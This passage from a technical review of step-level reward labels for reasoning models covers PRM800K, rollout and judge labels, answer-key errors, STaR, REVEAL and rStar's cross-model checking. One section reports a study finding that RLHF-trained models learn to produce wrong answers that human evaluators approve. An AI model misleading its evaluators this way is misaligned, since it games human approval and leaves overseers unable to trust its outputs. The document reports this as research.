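Cui and colleagues based the judge method on *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which they rebuilt because its code wasn't available. The fairest comparison for SWE-MILE is with an otherwise identical version without step rewards, which scored 59.4% and 34.7%. Step rewards added 4.4 and 4.6 points to those scores and cut the average number of turns per task on SWE-bench Verified from 115.5 to 81.8.

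Some of this gain may come from partial credit. The outcome-only versions were trained only on whether a patch passed, while the step rewards reflected how many tests it fixed and which files mattered. Rewarding the share of tests passed at the end would have separated the effect of partial credit from that of rewarding individual steps, but Cui and colleagues didn't test this. GraphGPO used the same test counts and file information and gained much less, so the information alone wasn't enough to produce the full gain.

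*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effects better, though on a different task. It trained a model to write tests that are correct and expose a bug, and compared applying each step's score to that step with merging the scores into one reward for the whole trajectory. It concluded that keeping the scores separate helped. The combined success rate was 27.7%, compared with 25.2% for outcome rewards alone.

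### Do step labels win at equal cost?

For bug fixing, the SWE-MILE result suggests that they do. The system ran the tests about four times per attempt, which took roughly 36 seconds of processor time, compared with 327 seconds for the model to write its responses. Most of the testing ran in parallel on otherwise idle processors, so it added only about two seconds of waiting per attempt. This is one study with one small model, and it reports each method's best checkpoint.

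The extra computation for step rewards becomes a larger problem when the tests are slow. Cui and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write whole repositories, and step rewards raised its score on NL2Repo-Bench from 28.0% to 33.1%. Each test run took about five minutes and each attempt needed about 27 runs, so an attempt that took the agent half an hour required more than two hours of testing. Four copies of the test environment ran in parallel. The comparison doesn't show what outcome-only training could have achieved with the same total computation.

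The method also needs trusted tests for every training task. A trained step scorer could work without tests, but few are available for code. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) searched in September 2026 for a code scorer with downloadable weights, but found none that suited its task and met its licensing requirements. It used a scorer trained on mathematics instead.

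## Human labels, from PRM800K to commonsense questions

A person can judge a step by reading it, even when there are no tests to run and no final answer to compare. The best-known collection of such judgements is PRM800K, about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI released in 2023. It covers only mathematics, where labellers can look up the right answer. On commonsense questions, people disagree more about what counts as a valid step, and sometimes about the answer itself.

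### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had already tried human step labels on a small scale. Labellers marked the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. The team removed about 20% of the data, either because labellers agreed too little with others or because problems were ambiguous, and kept 9,856 labels.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 80 times as many labels, on the harder MATH problems. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that many of the labellers were doctoral students in mathematics and physics who earned a little more than teaching assistants.

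Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. For example, one problem leads to 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7). If the next line is 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, it gets a positive label because it is correct and makes progress, while 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 would get a negative label.

The PRM800K paper defines "neutral" in two ways. The main text uses it for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a valid but unhelpful suggestion. The labelling instructions use it for steps that are correct and easy to check but don't advance the solution. A misleading step would be neutral under the first definition but probably negative under the second. The team decided how to count neutral steps only when scoring solutions, and counting them as positive worked best.

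For most of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step. This kept the cost down, because a person judging a whole solution without an answer to check it against has to find the first mistake anyway. Stopping there also makes some labelling errors more harmful. A labeller who wrongly rejects a valid step leaves the later steps unlabelled, and one who misses an error goes on to label steps that rest on it.

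Lightman and colleagues began by having people label several alternatives for each next step. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. They then switched to having people label complete solutions, over ten rounds. In each round, they ranked new solutions with their latest process reward model and sent labellers the highest-ranked ones that had a wrong final answer, because obvious mistakes would have been of little use for training. In a small-scale simulation, this way of choosing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

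The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. In the second phase only 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, so labellers usually knew there was an error to find. Even so, 74.1% of the steps they labelled were correct.

To join the second phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. This filter was loose, since someone who would match on only 65% of such questions in the long run would still pass about 12% of the time. The team therefore mixed 10 to 20 more test questions into each round and removed labellers whose work got worse.

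The full collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The team removed quality-control labels and steps that labellers couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. The estimate comes from a comment on the dataset's public issue tracker, so it deserves less weight than a systematic audit.

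### What the labels achieved

The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could give the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.99 give 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.20, the product falls to 0.18.

On 500 MATH problems, a model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer from many samples 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on outcome labels and 69.6% for a majority vote. But the two models had also learned from different solutions. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical solutions with different labels, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data they tried.

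The advantage carried over to recent exams that the model could not have seen. On 234 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote. In chemistry alone, the scores were 80.0%, 68.9% and 71.7% respectively. These subjects involve a lot of calculation, so the result is encouraging for science problems but is weak evidence about arguments in ordinary language.

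### Rollouts, a judge and people

Lightman said in his talk that the cost of human data grows linearly with its amount. Developers therefore wanted to know whether automatic labels could replace human labels. Zhang and colleagues, whose comparison of rollout and human labels is described earlier, also tested labels from a model judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled the same solutions as the rollouts.

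| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of eight, right answers | ProcessBench, average | ProcessBench, GSM8K | ProcessBench, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

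A majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, and all four models did slightly worse at choosing answers. They differed much more at finding errors. Rollout labels gave the best result on the easy GSM8K problems, but on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH the model trained on them found only 12.1% of first errors and accepted only 54.4% of sound solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels was lenient, accepting 95.4% of sound solutions but finding only 22.3% of errors. The model trained on human labels accepted 86.3% of sound solutions and found 29.8% of errors.

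PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so its lead on harder problems is evidence in favour of human labels. But its solutions came from a different model, which may account for some of the lead.

Zhang and colleagues next kept only the solutions on which the judge and the rollouts put the first error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, yet a model trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels and 61.2 for the judge itself.

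The final model also did better on the hardest cases, solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. It found the error in 53.9% of them, averaged over the four sets of problems, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K. So in mathematics, combining labels from two cheap, flawed sources can work better than using human labels, though the rollouts still needed a reference answer for every problem.

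### Why an answer key is a weak filter

Commonsense benchmarks also have reference answers, written by people. A developer can train on the trajectories whose final answers match them, but on multiple-choice questions a guess often matches too.

Suppose a share *s* of trajectories reason soundly and always reach the right answer, while the rest guess at random among *k* options. The unsound share of the trajectories that pass is

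[(1 − *s*)/*k*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*].

Suppose 40 of 100 trajectories are sound and the other 60 end in a guess. If the question is yes/no, half of the guesses are correct. The developer keeps the 70 trajectories with correct answers, and 30 of them, or 43%, are unsound. With five options, only 12 of the 60 guesses are correct, and 23% of the kept trajectories are unsound.

| Trajectories with sound reasoning | Unsound share of those kept, yes/no | Unsound share of those kept, five options |
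|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 12% |
| 40% | 43% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% | 44% |

Agreement between two models is open to the same objection, since two that guess independently on a yes/no question will agree half the time.

Real guesses also tend to be better than random. CommonsenseQA has 12,247 everyday questions with five options each. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 30% of them can be answered correctly with simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question. If guesses were right 30% of the time, the unsound share in the 40% row would rise from 23% to 31%.

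### STaR: training on answers that match the key

Zelikman and colleagues trained a model with this kind of filter. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, ten questions with worked reasoning, then had it write reasoning and an answer for each of the 9,741 CommonsenseQA training questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next set. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

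A model can't learn this way from questions it never gets right. For those, the team told the model the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so it looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning | 60.0% |
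| STaR, without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR, with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), fine-tuned to give answers | 73.0% |

The gain over 60.0% suggests that writing out the reasoning helped, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. If every trajectory were either sound or a random guess, the starting accuracy of 36.6% would mean that about 21% were sound, and 43% of the trajectories kept in the first round would be lucky guesses. At 72.5% accuracy, the share of lucky guesses would be about 9%. The answer key is therefore a weaker check on reasoning at the start, when the model is less accurate.

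The answer key is an even weaker check on trajectories written with a hint, because a model that has been given the answer can match it regardless of its reasoning. In the final version, 8.5% of the training questions relied on such trajectories, and 78.2% relied on trajectories written without a hint.

Zelikman and colleagues describe several kinds of bad reasoning behind right answers. In one, the model states that the answer must have the property mentioned in the question, then asserts without justification that one option has it. One of the worked examples in their prompt isn't much better. The question is where you put grapes just before checking out, and the reasoning is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This mostly repeats the question, and a model that imitates it will learn to do the same.

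Sampling more varied attempts didn't solve the problem, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. On arithmetic, the model's written working became nonsense.

The team also ran a small study of the reasoning itself, using 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. Twenty crowdworkers each saw ten of the questions and ranked three explanations by how well they justified the answer: one from before training, one from after and one written by a person. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. Zelikman and colleagues take this second result as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from crowdworkers, rather than that the model reasons at a human level. The rankings show which explanation readers found most convincing,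 but no one checked whether the steps were valid.

Zelikman and colleagues left the filtering of bad reasoning on yes/no questions as an open problem. One solution is to have people mark the errors, as *AutoPRM* (2024) did for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Its annotators marked the first step that was incorrect or that made the right answer impossible to reach unless that step was revised. The second criterion, which comes from mathematics, is of little use here because a yes/no answer can come out right after almost any mistake, so annotators have to judge the reasoning itself.

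### REVEAL: separating facts from logic

A step in an everyday argument can state something false or fail to follow from what came before. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, had people label these two errors separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains three language models' answers to questions from four sources: StrategyQA, sports questions, questions that combine two facts from Wikipedia, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week.

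For one group of labels, annotators went through the whole answer and decided whether each step was relevant, whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both, and whether the inference was valid. They judged validity as if every stated fact were true. In the paper's example, an answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference is valid even though the population of Texas is wrong.

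The second group of labels covers the facts. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked it as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. Five people from a pool of 13, all of whom had gone through three pilot rounds, labelled each item and wrote a reason for every label.

Agreement was still modest. Jacovi and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha,

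α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, so annotators disagreed about half as often as they would have by chance. In 18% of answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators shared. The team moved these answers into a separate set and examined why people had split.

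| Source of difficulty | Disputed factual steps (199) | Disputed logical steps (52) |
|---|---|---|
| How much general knowledge to apply | 25.6% | 15.4% |
| What the label categories mean | 23.6% | – |
| Specialised knowledge | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Claim stated too firmly | 13.1% | – |
| Unclear reference or standard | 12.6% | 30.8% |
| Averages and ranges | 10.1% | – |
| Calculation or units | – | 42.3% |
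| Invalid inference in an earlier step | 0.5% | 28.8% |
| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23.1% |

A step can appear in more than one row. Some of these disagreements can be resolved. A calculator settles arithmetic, and clearer instructions would help with the label categories. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest recruiting people who know the subject. But if a step contains an unclear reference, two careful readers can reasonably interpret it differently. Forcing a majority label on such a step would remove evidence of the ambiguity from the training data.

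On the answers with adequate agreement, annotators found 87.5% of the inferences valid but only 43.8% of the factual steps fully supported. Only 200 of 1,002 answers had no fault of either kind. However, when the team checked 40 of the unsupported steps, 21 were true. In most of those cases the paragraphs were relevant, but confirming the step took further knowledge, such as which football teams play in Spain's top league. If a developer treated "unsupported" as "wrong", roughly half of those labels would be false negatives.

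### Disputed answer keys

The answer key can also be at fault, either because its author made a mistake or because the question has no single right answer. A developer can correct a mistake, but has to drop an ambiguous question or accept several answers.

*KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 GSM8K problems and checked those on which OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key. It found 11 wrong answers in the key, which it corrected, and 9 ambiguous questions, which it removed. This check can't find a wrong answer that o3 also gives, so the true number may be higher. Lightman, in passing, put the share of GSM8K questions with mistaken answers at about 6%.

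Ambiguity is harder to avoid in commonsense questions. Zelikman and colleagues mention a CommonsenseQA question about where Billy might be if he buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the answer key gives train station. No further fact about the world would settle which is right, and training on this key penalises every trajectory that reaches "airport" by sensible reasoning.

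Zelikman and colleagues write that CommonsenseQA has many such questions and many typing errors, but they give no count. People score 89% on it. The other 11% must be a mix of their own mistakes, wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

Expert questions can also have wrong official answers. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) drew 200 problems from a version of HLE that other researchers had already checked and corrected. A further expert review excluded 18 for reasons including ambiguity, unverifiable answers and inadequate explanations. Of the remaining 182, 15 still had a wrong official answer: 13 contained mathematical errors and 2 were corrupted text. When graded against the corrected answers, the strongest model gained 11 problems and lost none, so training on the original answers would have penalized 11 correct responses.

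Answer keys for other tasks can be much less accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL problems, which ask a model to turn a question into a database query.

### Fluent answers that mislead people

A labeller's error rate also depends on the source of the solution. A model trained on human approval gets the same reward for a wrong solution that convinces people as for a correct one, and the wrong one may be easier to produce.

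*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy with a reward based on human judgements. It used reading questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset, and a program could check the answers to both. The researchers recruited experts from universities and the freelance site Upwork to judge answers that models wrote before and after RLHF.

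The researchers compared how often the answers were correct with how often people approved them. They measured the false-positive rate, or how often people approved wrong answers, only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Otherwise, the trained model might have seemed more misleading just because the questions it still got wrong were harder to judge. On both tasks, RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and approval rose by more than the improvement in correctness could explain.

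A made-up example shows why this matters for training data. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and people approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 65% of all answers, and 69% of the approved answers are right. If training raises approval of wrong answers to 60% and changes nothing else, overall approval rises to 75%, which looks like progress, but the share of approved answers that are right falls to 60%.

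PRM800K had some protection against this because its labellers knew the correct final answer and its policy never trained on their approval. Someone judging an open-ended answer has no known correct answer to check it against, and in the STaR study, crowdworkers preferred a model's explanations to those that people had written.

### Cost and help from models

Careful human labels remain expensive, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives cost and effort as the reason human step labels are difficult to scale. For ProcessBench, the agreement figures from Zheng and colleagues imply roughly 19,000 expert readings, including those of discarded solutions, to get 3,400 labelled solutions, or more than five readings per labelled solution.

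Among the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH that the team kept, the first three experts to read each solution agreed on 80.1% of the sound solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. This is partly because readers of a flawed solution must agree on where the first error is, as well as whether there is one. Even doctoral students in mathematics became hesitant and slow without a reference solution.

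Newer models make this work even harder because they write long solutions in which they correct their own mistakes. Labels that stop at the first error would miss these corrections, so *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also labels whether later steps build on an error or correct it. It uses language models as labellers because the solutions are long, and acknowledges that the labels can be no better than those models' reasoning.

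A possible compromise is to have models assist people. Zheng and colleagues point to earlier work that trained models to write critiques for human evaluators, in which more capable models wrote better critiques. By early 2025, some models were good enough at finding errors to make this plausible. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and correctly judged 91.7% of sound ones to be free of errors. But ProcessBench leaves out every solution on which the experts couldn't agree, which is where a labeller would most want help. A critique that confidently points to the wrong step may also mislead a tired reader.

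OpenAI used a form of assisted labelling in the SWE-bench Pro audit described earlier. A program built on language models examined the tasks and the models' failed attempts and flagged likely flaws. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, but five experienced engineers still reviewed each one independently, and the team looked further into any disagreement. Experts can spend less time by writing a rubric once and leaving the marking to a model.

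The cheapest arrangement is for a model to write all the labels and people to check a sample. *PRO-Step* (2026) did this for a policy that answers questions by searching for documents and reasoning about them. QwQ-32B labelled the steps, and the researchers labelled 50 trajectories themselves by the same criteria. Their labels matched the model's on 84% of steps.

That average hides large differences between kinds of step. A second check, against a frontier model's labels, used Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. For reasoning steps, the labellers had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information", which *PRO-Step* describes as inherently subjective. These steps made up 10% of the audit, so the low agreement on them barely affected the overall figure. In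 a commonsense argument that doesn't use search, nearly every step is a reasoning step.

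## rStar on StrategyQA: two models checking each other

rStar, the August 2024 system that rStar-Math cites for general reasoning, replaces the human reader with a second language model. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* tested it on four sets of mathematics problems and on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions leave the solver to work out which steps are needed. According to *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), a StrategyQA question takes about three steps on average.

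### How rStar chooses an answer

Both models are small, and neither gets extra training. The first runs a tree search like the one in rStar-Math, with 32 rollouts per question. At each point it can write one step, write all the remaining steps, ask and answer a sub-question, answer a sub-question again, or rephrase the question.

rStar has no reference answer to score a rollout with. It uses the first model's own votes instead: the reward is the level of support for the rollout's answer in a majority vote, and the search adds it to every step on the path. A step's value therefore shows how popular the resulting answers are with the first model, which may differ from how often they are right.

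The second model, Phi3-mini, then checks every trajectory. rStar cuts each one at a random point between 20% and 80% of its steps, and Phi3-mini finishes the problem from the steps before the cut. If its answer matches the trajectory's, rStar keeps the trajectory. The first model then chooses among the remaining trajectories by multiplying each one's reward by the confidence in its answer.

One example in the paper gives *a* + *b* = 8, *b* + *c* = −3 and *a* + *c* = −5, and asks for *abc*. The trajectory adds the equations to get *a* + *b* + *c* = 0 and correctly ends with −120. The checker receives the steps up to that sum and completes the solution. In one completion it also reaches −120, so the trajectory passes. In another it miscalculates −3 − 5 as −2 and ends with −30, which would lead rStar to reject a correct trajectory. The matching completion also contains an error: it states that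 *a* + (−3 − *b*) = 5, but the left side is *a* + *c*, which is −5. This doesn't affect the result because rStar compares only the final answers.

rStar and rStar-Coder use agreement differently. In rStar-Coder, a model writes each program separately and a computer runs them all on at least 50 inputs. rStar compares one answer per question, which no program computes, and the checking model has already read part of the solution. rStar's check is closer to a rollout label, except that the completion has to match the trajectory's own answer instead of a trusted one. A trajectory therefore passes if it and the completion reach the same wrong answer.

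### Large gains in arithmetic, small ones on StrategyQA

The clearest comparison uses 128 samples per question from LLaMA3-8B, without the tree search. Replacing majority voting with the second model's check raised accuracy from 67.55% to 85.06% on GSM8K, but only from 63.31% to 65.65% on StrategyQA. Majority voting got about a third of the answers wrong on both benchmarks, so the room for improvement was similar. The check cut errors by 54% on GSM8K and 6% on StrategyQA.

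The next table shows how many percentage points the check added over a majority vote when each was used with rStar's own search. "One attempt" is the model's accuracy when it answers once, after seeing a few worked examples.

| First model | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, gain from check | StrategyQA, one attempt | StrategyQA, gain from check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.5% | 36.7 | 58.8% | 5.7 |
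| Mistral-7B | 36.5% | 17.3 | 65.7% | 0.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.2% | 11.1 | 64.1% | 2.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.5% | 2.4 | 68.4% | 0.1 |
| Phi3-mini, checking itself | 83.5% | 0.2 | 63.6% | 1.8 |

Nearly all the StrategyQA scores in the paper are multiples of 1/687, so the test set evidently had 687 questions. At that size, the gains range from one question for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to 39 for LLaMA2-7B.

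The pattern has two exceptions. Phi3-mini gained more on StrategyQA than on GSM8K, where its majority vote was already right 90.4% of the time. The check also added more for LLaMA3-8B on StrategyQA (2.3 points) than on GSM8K (0.8 points) when the trajectories came from RAP, an earlier search method that only poses sub-questions. Perhaps RAP's trajectories rarely included the right answer to the GSM8K questions it was getting wrong, which would limit the gain because the check can only choose among answers that the search produces.

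### Why a match on a yes/no question is weak evidence

Suppose two models answer a question independently and are right with probabilities *p* and *q*. When either is wrong, it picks one of *m* wrong answers, all equally likely. Both models are right with probability *pq*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and their wrong answers then match one time in *m*. So

P(right given agreement) = *pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/*m*].

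A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

| Accuracy of each model | Yes/no question | Five options | 100 possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 42.4% | 94.8% |

The last row matters even for models with good average scores, because most models get certain misleading questions wrong. When models agree on the answer to such a yes/no question, their agreement is evidence that the answer is wrong. Majority voting has the same weakness, since more samples make a wrong majority more certain. Phi3-mini's majority-vote accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 64.3% with 8 samples to 59.5% with 128.

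Assuming 100 equally likely wrong answers underestimates how often two models give the same wrong answer in arithmetic, because some mistakes are much more common than others. If one number accounts for half of each model's wrong answers to a problem, two wrong answers match at least a quarter of the time, which is no better than on a multiple-choice question with five options.

The formula describes one trajectory and one check, but rStar chooses among many trajectories. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the search produces 12 trajectories ending in "yes" and 20 ending in "no". If the checker's completions are right 70% of the time, about 8 of the right trajectories and 6 of the wrong ones survive. The first model then chooses among the survivors using scores based on its own vote, which favoured "no". If the question were arithmetic instead, and the checker's mistakes were spread over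 100 numbers, usually none of the 20 wrong trajectories would survive.

The number of possible wrong answers is probably not the only cause, because Phi3-mini is also much less accurate on StrategyQA than on GSM8K. With Phi3-mini's and LLaMA3-8B's StrategyQA accuracies, the formula gives a 76% chance that an answer they agree on is correct. This would rise to 90% if Phi3-mini were as accurate on StrategyQA as it is on GSM8K, or to 99.7% if its accuracy stayed the same but there were 100 possible wrong answers.

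### A different checker or a better one

The rStar team compared several checkers for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, but only on GSM8K.

| Checker | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 88.70% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself | 88.78% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 89.52% |
| Phi3-mini | 91.13% |
| GPT-4 | 92.57% |

When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct checked its own reasoning, it gained one question out of 1,319. That would be expected if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and it seems to favour using a different model as the checker. But Phi3-mini is also better at maths, scoring 83.5% in one attempt compared with 74.5% for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, so any advantage it has as a checker could come from its accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require a checker from another family that is no better at the task than LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

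The gains in the earlier table suggest that skill matters a lot. On GSM8K, weaker first models always gained more from Phi3-mini's check, and the order is nearly the same on StrategyQA. With rStar, LLaMA2-7B reached 63.9% on GSM8K and Mistral-7B reached 81.9%, but Phi3-mini alone gets 83.5% in a single attempt, so using Phi3-mini alone would have been simpler and more accurate. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct provides the best evidence that two models can do better together, since it reached 91.1%, slightly above the 90.7% that Phi3-mini reached with its own search.

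On StrategyQA, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct is the better solver of the two, and it answered one more question correctly with Phi3-mini's check. Mistral-7B gained six questions from Phi3-mini's check, while Phi3-mini gained 12 by checking itself. These numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that checking with a second model works better than self-checking on commonsense questions.

Asking a model to judge its own solutions worked less well than having it complete them, and scored 86.6% on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K trajectories, below the majority vote. The idea came from *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). For arithmetic, their method hides a number in the question, adds the proposed answer as a fact, and has the model recover the hidden number. Most general questions have no number to hide, so the model only says whether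 the statements are true. With an OpenAI model of the time, the method added 4.3 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on CommonsenseQA. The gap between arithmetic and commonsense questions therefore predates rStar and doesn't depend on its particular check.

### Mistakes in the steps the checker receives

The formula also assumes that the two answers are independent, but rStar's checker starts from the first model's steps. If an early step gives the wrong date for an invention and the checker accepts it, the checker will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, and rStar will count the match in the trajectory's favour.

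Having many possible wrong answers doesn't protect against inherited mistakes. If two models are each 70% accurate, and the checker follows an inherited mistake to the same wrong answer in a quarter of the wrong trajectories, the share of kept trajectories that are right falls from 99.8% to 86.6% with 100 possible wrong answers, and from 84.5% to 77.5% on yes/no questions.

In mathematics, a bad start can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) made models continue from the first 15% of one of their own wrong solutions to AIME problems, and accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) took problems that a small model solved in more than 94% of attempts and had the model continue from the opening of a rare failed attempt. Accuracy tended to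 fall towards zero as the opening got longer. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), continuations of failed AIME attempts often succeeded when the attempt was cut off early, but the success rate dropped sharply with later cuts.

A checker that sees 20% of a wrong trajectory is therefore much more likely to avoid the mistake than one that sees 80%. In all three studies, though, the models continued their own text, and a different model might notice more mistakes.

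Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested how well 15 models recover from misleading steps. They took problems that the models could solve and inserted reasoning about a different question into the solution. The models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. Better solvers did not recover more often. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics scores but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. A developer who picks a checker by its test scores could therefore choose one that follows mistakes. A plausible false statement on the right topic may be harder to catch than reasoning about another question, which is fairly easy to recognise.

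The rStar team saw an advantage in showing the checker some steps, because a good start makes the problem easier to finish. Li and Goyal found that this help is limited on hard problems. They took mathematics problems that models solved at most once in eight attempts and gave the models correct opening steps from a stronger model. On the problems that were hard for all the models tested, no model finished more than 9.2% correctly. A correct trajectory for such a problem would usually fail rStar's check.

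Another problem is that newer models write long solutions, which can state the final answer well before the end. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning. In one AIME example, the stronger model had already written the final answer 70% of the way through. If rStar cut that solution at 80%, the checker could copy the answer.

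### Tests on general questions since 2025

More recent studies check answers differently from rStar but cover more models and subjects. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had two models answer separately, so the second could not copy the first's mistakes. They used AUROC to measure how well a match separates right answers from wrong ones. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that get a match and the share of wrong answers that don't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

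Where the second model was at least moderately more accurate than the first, the average score was 0.90 on GSM8K, 0.76 on the multiple-choice test MMLU and about 0.79 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. A likely reason for the low TriviaQA score is that the checking models often didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, one of these models, got 90% of GSM8K questions right but only 65% on TriviaQA, even with a passage to read. Different wordings of the same answer may also have failed to match. Both problems cause right answers to be rejected. A shortage of possible wrong answers can't explain the low score, because TriviaQA answers are free text.

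Gorbett and Jana also measured how improbable the first model's answer was under the second model. On TriviaQA this worked much better when the second model was far more accurate than the first (0.78) than when their accuracy was similar (0.59), probably because models of similar ability lack some of the same facts. On MMLU the gap in accuracy made no clear difference.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged finished solutions instead of completing them. The study covered 37 models and nine sets of problems, and measured

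gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (share of all solutions that are right).

Judges from another model family gave the largest gains, and self-checking gave the smallest. Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and the science questions in GPQA. Lu and colleagues point out that a completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

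They also suggest why self-checking adds little for newer models, which already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

*Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2025) tested a version of Phi3-mini, the model rStar uses as its checker. The model judged solutions step by step, and half of the solutions had right final answers. On one GSM8K set, it accepted 90% of the right solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. On the matching CommonsenseQA set, it accepted 91% of the right solutions and 90% of the wrong ones, so its approval barely distinguished between them. These results are a poor sign for its use on commonsense questions, though it might be better at completing solutions than at judging them.

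Repeating rStar's check from several cuts in the reasoning could strengthen it with little extra computation. Cheng and colleagues had smaller models continue a stronger model's reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options. Accepting the first answer that two small models shared gave an accuracy 8.0 points below the stronger model's own. Requiring the same shared answer at two consecutive cuts reduced the loss to 3.0 points, and doing this with four small models reduced it to 0.7. Cheng and colleagues still warn that several models can agree on a wrong answer.

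### From choosing answers to labelling training data

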